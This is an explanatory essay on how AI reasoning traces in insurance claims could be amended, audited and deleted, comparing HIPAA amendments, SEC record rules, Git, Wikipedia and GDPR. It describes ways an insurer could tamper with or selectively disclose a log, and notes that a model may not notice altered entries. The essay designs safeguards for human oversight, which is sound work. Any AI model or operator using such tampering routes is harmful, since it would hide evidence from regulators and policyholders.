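In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Its presentation about the plan, *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026), lists the criteria for tamper-resistance, audit reports, amendments and integrity among them. The final rule cut 14 criteria and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that ONC kept all 13 privacy and security criteria because most commenters opposed removing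 them. The requirements for audit logs and amendments should therefore remain under the final rule. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review that the Government Accountability Office prepared for Congress.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes the certification programme as voluntary. A certificate shows what a product can do, but it doesn't guarantee that a hospital uses every feature or checks its logs.

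The argument that saved the criteria also applies to reasoning traces. According to Gayed, hospitals and doctors feared that developers would drop security features to save money, leaving healthcare providers to check for them. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract. Policyholders are in a worse position because they have no say in which software their insurer buys. If developers built tamper-evident logs only when customers demanded them, the customer would be the insurer, which might prefer a log it could edit.

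### Amending entry two

Under the health-record model, the employee who wants to reword entry two would leave the original sentence alone and add an amendment as entry nine of the insurer's log. The reviewer's decision and any later argument would follow as further entries, each linked to entry two. Anyone who opened entry two would see them together:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Original entry, by the assistant | "The damage looks like a covered burst pipe." |
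| Amendment, by a named claims handler | "This was a first guess. The assistant had not yet looked up the policy." |
| Reason and evidence | A stranger could mistake the guess for a finding; entry three shows the later lookup |
| Decision, by a named reviewer | Accepted, with the date |
| Disagreement, by the policyholder | "It was not a guess. My claim form described a burst pipe." |
| Rebuttal, by the insurer | "The form described the damage but could not show whether the policy covered it." |

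A handler who wanted to hide the original finding would gain nothing, because the regulator could still read it.

This example goes slightly beyond the HIPAA procedure, which lets patients file a statement of disagreement only when a hospital refuses their request for an amendment. Here the insurer has accepted its own employee's amendment, and the policyholder objects to it. A rule for traces should cover both situations.

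The insurer could also leave the policyholder's disagreement out of what it sends the regulator, because an amendment is logged after the entry it amends. If the log is a tree of hashes, the insurer could prove that the log contains entry two without revealing entries nine onwards, where the disagreement is recorded. The rule should therefore require the insurer to disclose an entry together with everything linked to it. The policyholder should keep a copy of the disagreement and proof that it is in the log, so that they can expose an incomplete disclosure.

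HIPAA lets a hospital send an accurate summary instead of the attached documents. This rule suits traces poorly, because the insurer would be summarising its opponent's argument when it could send the full text with almost no effort.

The insurer should also send the amendment to anyone who already has entry two and might act on it. For example, if it shared the entry with another insurer investigating the same policyholder, a correction in its own log would not reach that company.

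If the insurer reopens the claim, the assistant could read the amendment too. The policyholder's statement needs more care. A person can easily see that it comes from one side of a dispute, but a model may give it too much weight, especially if it resembles the model's own reasoning. The rule that a statement of disagreement must accompany the record should apply to what people read, and the insurer can decide separately what to put in the model's context.

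### When the grounds for refusal do not fit

The insurer could not simply copy HIPAA's four grounds for refusing an amendment. A medical note is usually a statement about the patient, so it is accurate if it is true of the patient. A trace entry can be accurate either because it matches what the model wrote or because what it says about the insurance claim is true.

Suppose the assistant wrote that the pipe burst on 12 June, when it burst on 12 January. An insurer could refuse every request to correct such mistakes on the ground that the log accurately records the assistant's reasoning.

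The two kinds of error need different amendments. If the logging software saved "June" when the model had written "January", the amendment should state that the log is wrong and give the model's actual words. If the model itself wrote "June", the amendment should give the correct date and say clearly that the model used the wrong one. Otherwise, an auditor might think the model had the right date when it refused the claim.

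An insurer using a closed model could also use the ground that someone else created the information as a loophole, arguing that the provider's model wrote entry two and that the policyholder should ask the provider. The provider may have no relationship with the policyholder and no way to judge when the pipe burst. The insurer should handle the request because it used the reasoning to decide the claim. It would need the provider's help only to establish what the model originally wrote.

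HIPAA also allows a hospital to refuse to amend information that the patient has no right to inspect. Under the same rule, a policyholder could not challenge sealed reasoning, or any reasoning the insurer chose not to disclose. A right to amend would be of little use to the policyholder without at least a summary of the reasoning. A correction to the summary should apply only to the summary, because neither the policyholder nor the insurer can tell whether the sealed reasoning contains the same mistake.

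### Who can explain what an entry meant

A doctor who wrote "patient unreliable" can attach an addendum explaining that they meant the patient was unsure of dates, not lying. The doctor may remember the conversation and is professionally answerable for the explanation. But doctors can forget or try to protect themselves, so a reader should trust an addendum written the next day more than one written after a lawsuit.

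A similar explanation is harder to get from the claims assistant. If the insurer asks it a month later what it meant by "looks like", the model reads the old entry and produces a plausible interpretation. It has no separate memory of writing the entry and may not be the same version of the model. As the detection experiments showed, it might also fail to notice that someone had altered the entry.

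The model's later answer could still be useful. It might include a detail that a reader could confirm, such as that entry two came before the policy lookup. But the insurer should label the answer as a new interpretation, with its date and the model version, and should not present it as the original author's testimony.

The same caution applies to employees. A handler can attest that the policyholder's form gave January as the date, because the handler can read the form, but cannot attest that the assistant "really meant" something else. An amendment about the facts of the claim can therefore be strong evidence, while one about the assistant's intentions is only an opinion. To support a statement about what influenced the assistant, the insurer could attach the results of repeated runs with and without the disputed sentence and let the regulator judge them.

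### Who should decide

Under HIPAA, patients can ask a hospital to amend their records, and the hospital decides whether to do so. The hospital may not be neutral, since the disputed note could reveal its own mistake. The procedure compensates for this by letting patients attach a statement of disagreement if the hospital refuses.

For a claims trace, the policyholder is in roughly the patient's position and the insurer in the hospital's. This comparison works quite well when the policyholder wants the amendment, but less well when the insurer does, because the insurer would then be requesting the change, approving it and keeping the log while its own conduct is under scrutiny. An amendment the insurer adds after a complaint might be an honest clarification or an attempt to prepare its defence.

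The handler and the policyholder should both be able to attach signed and dated comments without anyone's approval, subject to reasonable limits on length and abuse. Deciding whether a comment is correct should be a separate power, so that either party can record a disagreement before it is settled.

Someone outside the claims team should decide whether the insurer formally accepts an amendment. HIPAA has a similar safeguard for patients who are refused access to their records. For some refusals, if the patient asks, a health professional who was not directly involved must review the decision. An independent reviewer would slow decisions, but the insurer would need one only for formal amendments.

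If the amendment could affect a disputed claim, the regulator or an independent complaints body should make the final decision, because even an employee outside the claims team may want the insurer to win. The provider should confirm what its model wrote if the log's accuracy is in doubt, but it has no special knowledge of whether the damage was covered. The assistant should not decide on amendments to its own trace, since it cannot testify to its earlier reasons or be held accountable for the result.

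None of these people should be able to erase entry two as part of an amendment. Otherwise, an insurer could remove an embarrassing sentence and call the deletion a correction. If the entry contains bank details, or the policyholder has a legal right to have personal data deleted, as people in Europe sometimes do, deletion calls for a separate decision under different rules.

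## Version histories and the duty to delete

An amendment leaves the original wording readable, so it can't remove bank details that the insurer has to delete. Git and Wikipedia both keep old versions, but they handle removal very differently.

### Git

Git is the program most software developers use to keep track of versions of their code. Suppose the insurer stores its claims log in Git. Each time someone saves a version, Git creates a record called a commit, which contains a snapshot of the files, a name, a date, a short message and the ID of the previous commit. Git computes the new commit's ID by hashing all of this:

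```
ID2 = H(snapshot 2 | name, date, message | ID1)
ID3 = H(snapshot 3 | name, date, message | ID2)
```

Each ID therefore depends on the whole history before it, as in a hash chain. (Within a snapshot, Git arranges the files' hashes in a Merkle tree.)

People can still rewrite the history, and Git has commands for this because developers like to tidy their work before sharing it. If a handler rewords entry two, Git creates a new commit for it and new copies of all the later commits, each with a new ID. The label that marks the current version moves to the end of the new chain. The old commits usually stay on the handler's computer for a few weeks, until Git deletes commits that no label leads to. The handler can also overwrite the copy on the insurer's server, unless an administrator has set the server to block this.

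As with any hash chain, a regulator would notice the change only by comparing the history with a commit ID recorded before it. The name and date on a commit prove little, because Git accepts whatever the user enters. The handler could put the assistant's name on the new wording unless the insurer requires digital signatures.

Removing bank details from an old version works the same way and changes the same IDs. The regulator would see a mismatch but could not tell from the IDs whether the insurer had deleted an account number or reworded a finding. Everyone else with a copy of the history would have to replace it, or the bank details could return the next time one of them uploaded their work.

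### Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the site keeps the earlier versions. A page's history lists each version with its date and editor, so readers can see what changed and restore the old text.

Some text, such as a private phone number, is too harmful to leave in a version history. Wikipedia's administrators can hide a version's text, its editor's name or the editor's comment. The version's line stays in the history, crossed out, and a public log normally shows who hid the material and why. A smaller group of trusted users can hide material from administrators too, and the log of those decisions is not public.

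If someone added a phone number to a Wikipedia article in version five and another editor removed it in version nine, an administrator has to hide versions five to eight, because each contains the whole article as it stood at the time. The hidden text remains in Wikipedia's database, so the people who run the site could still recover it.

This arrangement would suit an insurer that needed to keep bank details away from most of its staff during a dispute. A few people could still read the original, and everyone else could see that something was missing. But if the law required the insurer to delete the details, hiding them would not be enough.

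### The US securities rule

Financial regulators have had to decide whether a firm may change its records at all. In Rule 17a-4, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep records.

For 25 years, a broker-dealer that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage, also called WORM ("write once, read many"), so that nobody could overwrite or erase a record once it was written. In his *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, then SEC chair Gary Gensler compared this to burning a CD.

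In October 2022, the SEC added an alternative. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide by its staff, explains that a firm can now use a system that allows changes, provided that the firm can re-create the original. The system must keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail containing:

- every change to a record or deletion of any part of it;
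- the date and time when someone created, changed or deleted it;
- the identity of that person, where there is one;
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and reliable, and to re-create the original.

The SEC's reasons were mostly practical. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022), the SEC noted that many broker-dealers ran their businesses on systems they constantly updated. Those systems could not meet the write-once rule, so firms presumably had to keep a second copy for the regulator. The audit-trail option lets many of them use one system both to run the business and to keep the required records. The SEC also said the option would give firms more flexibility while protecting the authenticity and reliability of the original records. It kept write-once storage for firms that preferred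 it.

Under the audit-trail option, the insurer's employee could reword entry two in the claims system, but the regulator could still recover the assistant's sentence and see who had replaced it. The record would be versioned instead of append-only. The audit trail is the weak point because the staff guide calls for security but not for firms to deposit a fingerprint with an outsider. An administrator who can rewrite both the record and the trail might therefore leave no sign, as at many of the hospitals surveyed in 2013.

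The rule partly compensates by requiring an outside company or one of the firm's executives to formally promise to supply the records. The firm must also hand over a record together with its audit trail in a usable electronic format.

The SEC's rule for outside companies that hold a broker-dealer's records would be a helpful model for sealed reasoning traces. A cloud company can give the SEC a lighter promise, essentially not to obstruct access, only if the broker-dealer can get the records without the cloud company's help. If the broker-dealer must ask the company to decrypt them first, the SEC guide excludes the lighter promise, and the company must promise to supply true and complete copies itself. An insurer with sealed reasoning from Anthropic or OpenAI is in the same position, since only the provider can decrypt it. A similar rule for insurance would require the provider to promise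 the regulator a readable copy.

Both options require the firm to keep the original for a set period, even if it contains a customer's personal details. European law instead presumes that a company should delete personal data once it no longer needs them.

### The rights to correction and deletion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, to have personal data deleted (Article 17). The duty to honour these rights falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* states that a business customer is the controller of any personal data it puts into its requests. A European policyholder would therefore normally send a deletion request to the insurer.

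The right to deletion applies, for example, when a company no longer needs the data or had no legal basis for using them, but not when the company needs the data for a legal claim or must keep them under another law. While the policyholder is disputing the refusal, the insurer can usually keep entry two, and the policyholder will probably want it to. Article 18 also lets the policyholder ask the insurer to keep data for a legal claim but stop using them for most other purposes, which resembles Wikipedia's hidden versions.

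The conflict arises when the log still holds the claim after the dispute is over. The log is designed to keep every entry indefinitely, but the GDPR requires a time limit on storing personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has considered this problem for blockchains. Parts of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) do not cover a chain that one organisation runs for itself, which is roughly what the insurer's log would be. But the guidelines add that their protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that handles personal data, and the reasoning applies to other permanent logs.

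The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. It also rejects the assumption that a company may keep data for as long as the chain exists. If the designers included no way to delete data, the company may have to delete the whole chain. An insurer that put readable claims in a permanent log could have to destroy the evidence in thousands of other cases to comply with one deletion request.

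Correction is easier to reconcile with a permanent log than deletion is. The EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling an earlier one can sometimes be enough, even though the first entry stays in the chain. Article 16 also lets people complete a record with a supplementary statement. The amendment procedure borrowed from health records would therefore often work, though some corrections require deleting the inaccurate data.

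In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but that the right to correction did not let the candidate fix wrong answers afterwards. Accuracy depends on the purpose of the record, and an exam paper is meant to show what the candidate knew that day. By the same logic, the insurer might be able to keep the assistant's mistaken "June" as a record of what it wrote, but could not go on using that date to decide claims.

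### What the AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act are modest and do not apply yet, so they give an insurer little justification for keeping everything.

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the starting dates, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

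If a company introduces a system before the relevant date, the duty applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards or a public authority is meant to use it. The home insurer's claims assistant is probably outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes insurance only for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health cover, so the duty may not apply to it at all.

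The article requires neither reasoning traces nor tamper-evidence, even for high-risk systems. The text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* calls for logs of events that help people identify risks, notice major changes and monitor the system. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a technical guide, also notes that the Act does not specify what data other systems should record. A regulator could argue that reasoning should be logged because it helps to identify risks, but a company could argue that a list of inputs, tool calls and decisions is enough. A log that an administrator can edit might also satisfy the article.

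Article 19 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, also requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use such systems, according to *Record-Keeping*, BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes. In the Act, "provider" can mean a business that builds a system for its own use, so an insurer could have the provider's duties even if it bought the underlying model from someone else.

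None of this allows the insurer to keep a trace forever. However, in cases it supervises, the 2026 regulation lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies to retain data for an investigation, so a log also needs a way to pause deletion.

### Removing text without breaking the log

Sharif's draft keeps a fingerprint in the permanent log and the text in a separate system, which also makes deletion possible. When deletion is due, the insurer deletes the text, and the chain of fingerprints stays intact. The EDPB favours this arrangement and describes what remains as a record that has lost its meaning but still lets people verify the other entries.

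An operator can also put an encrypted copy in the log and later destroy the key. The Agent Flight Recorder already encrypts each event with a separate key, so an operator could make one event unreadable without affecting the rest. Destroying the key also works on backups, where finding and deleting every copy of a text can be difficult.

But destroying the key is less certain than deleting the text. The EDPB treats encrypted personal data as personal data, and warns that someone may eventually break any encryption scheme if the data stay on a chain indefinitely. Someone may also have copied the key beforehand, and a policyholder cannot verify that the insurer destroyed every copy.

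Both methods can remove more than necessary. Suppose entry two names the policyholder: "Anna Keller's damage looks like a covered burst pipe." Deleting the whole entry would remove the finding along with the name. To avoid this, the software can compute separate commitments for the name and the rest, each with its own long random value, then combine them:

```
c1 = H(r1 | "Anna Keller")
c2 = H(r2 | "'s damage looks like a covered burst pipe.")
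C  = H(c1 | c2)
```

The permanent log contains only C. To delete the name, the insurer erases "Anna Keller" and r1 but keeps c1. A regulator can recompute c2 from the remaining text and r2, combine it with c1 and compare the result with C. If they match, the remaining text is unaltered, and one piece is missing from the beginning.

The entry should also have a visible marker, such as "[Name removed on 4 May 2029 at the policyholder's request]". Without one, the sentence might read as if nothing were missing. The marker should show who approved the removal and on what legal ground, without hinting at the removed words.

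A dishonest insurer could delete "Refusing this would help with the monthly payout target" and label it "personal data removed". Anyone checking the log could tell that a piece was missing, but not what it contained. Someone outside the claims team should therefore read the text before it is removed and sign the marker. It would also help to fix how the entry is divided into pieces when the software first logs it. If only names and account numbers have commitments of their own, the insurer cannot remove an embarrassing sentence without also losing the text around it.

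### Why a bare hash may reveal the data

These methods leave a hash behind, and if it was computed without the random value, it could reveal what the insurer deleted. Suppose the log contains a plain SHA-256 hash of the policyholder's six-digit claim number. Anyone with the log can hash each of the million possible numbers until one matches, which takes an ordinary computer about a second.

Names can be recovered from a hash too, as short numbers can. If the insurer removes the name from entry two but leaves a plain hash of the original sentence, someone with the rest of the text can try one name after another until the hash matches. With a list of 50,000 policyholders, this takes at most 50,000 attempts. A regulator who knows the missing text is a name can do this, and so can a thief who has stolen the customer list.

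Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing* summarises official advice that data is easier to recover from a hash when people know what kind of information went into it, such as phone numbers from one Spanish operator.

With a commitment that uses a random value of 256 bits, an attacker has to guess that value as well as the claim number. There are about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. The value must be:

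- secret, because anyone who has it needs only a million guesses again;
- different for each item, because otherwise the same claim number would produce the same hash everywhere, and people could link the entries;
- stored outside the log, so that the insurer can destroy it together with the original data.

The legal position is less clear than the mathematics. The EDPB treats the hash as personal data while the insurer still has the random value. Once the insurer deletes the value, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided the value never leaked and the hash function remains secure. The EDPB is more confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. Combining a random value with SHA-256 does not guarantee this. The guidelines also advise against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain.

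Whether the remaining hash is anonymous may also depend on who holds it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public comment, explain that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. A consumer group that stores only the log's hashes might have no realistic way to connect them to a policyholder, while the insurer could do so from its files.

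The draft requires only that the chance of identification be insignificant. But data can stop being anonymous as techniques improve or more information becomes available, so the EDPB recommends checking again from time to time. An insurer that finds an old backup of its random values would have to treat the hashes as personal data again.

The rules may also change. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, reported that comments on the draft were open until 30 October 2026 and that EU lawmakers were discussing amendments to the GDPR that could affect what counts as personal data. Until the rules are settled, an insurer should not promise policyholders that what remains in the log is anonymous.

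### Following one name through the log

Suppose the dispute has ended, the insurer no longer needs the trace, and Anna Keller asks the insurer to delete her name. Her name probably appears in many places besides entry two.

| Where the name may appear | What the insurer has to do |
|---|---|
| Claim form, policy lookup, refusal letter, complaint, staff notes | Remove the name from each and leave a marker |
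| Summaries of the reasoning | Search them and remove the name |
| Sealed reasoning from a closed model | Delete the whole block, since the insurer cannot search it |
| Backups | Delete the name there too, or destroy the keys |
| Copies sent to another insurer | Tell the recipient about the deletion, where possible |

The last row follows from Article 19 of the GDPR, which requires a controller to notify recipients unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

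Sealed reasoning causes the greatest loss, because any thinking block written after the name first appears might repeat it, and Anthropic advises removing all such blocks.

In this case, the name first appears in the claim form, which the assistant reads before it does any reasoning. The insurer therefore has to delete all of the reasoning, even if the assistant never used the name. If Keller had asked the insurer to delete an account number that she first mentioned in her complaint, the insurer could have kept the reasoning behind the original refusal.

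Anthropic's advice applies to the history that developers send back to Claude. Removing the blocks from that history leaves them in the stored log, where they are evidence, so the insurer has to delete both copies.

With a downloadable model, the insurer could search the readable reasoning and remove only the name, but a search for "Anna Keller" would miss "Ms K." and "the claimant's sister, who also has a policy with us". The remaining details might identify her anyway. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The combination of a burst pipe on 12 January and a policy that expired in March could single out a claim in the same way, at least for anyone with the insurer's customer database.

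The insurer could avoid much of this by replacing the name before the assistant reads the claim form. The software would send "Claimant 7391" to the model and keep the link to Anna Keller in a separate table. It could insert the real name when it looked up the policy or sent the letter, without showing it to the model. The trace would contain the code instead of her name, and the insurer could later delete the table entry without destroying the trace.

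Deleting that entry would not automatically make the trace anonymous. According to guidance on dataprotection.ro, the Romanian privacy regulator's website, coded data can remain personal even after the organisation erases the information linking the codes to people. The software would also miss some names, perhaps in a photograph of a letter or a misspelt email. The insurer would then again have to delete all the sealed reasoning after the missed name.
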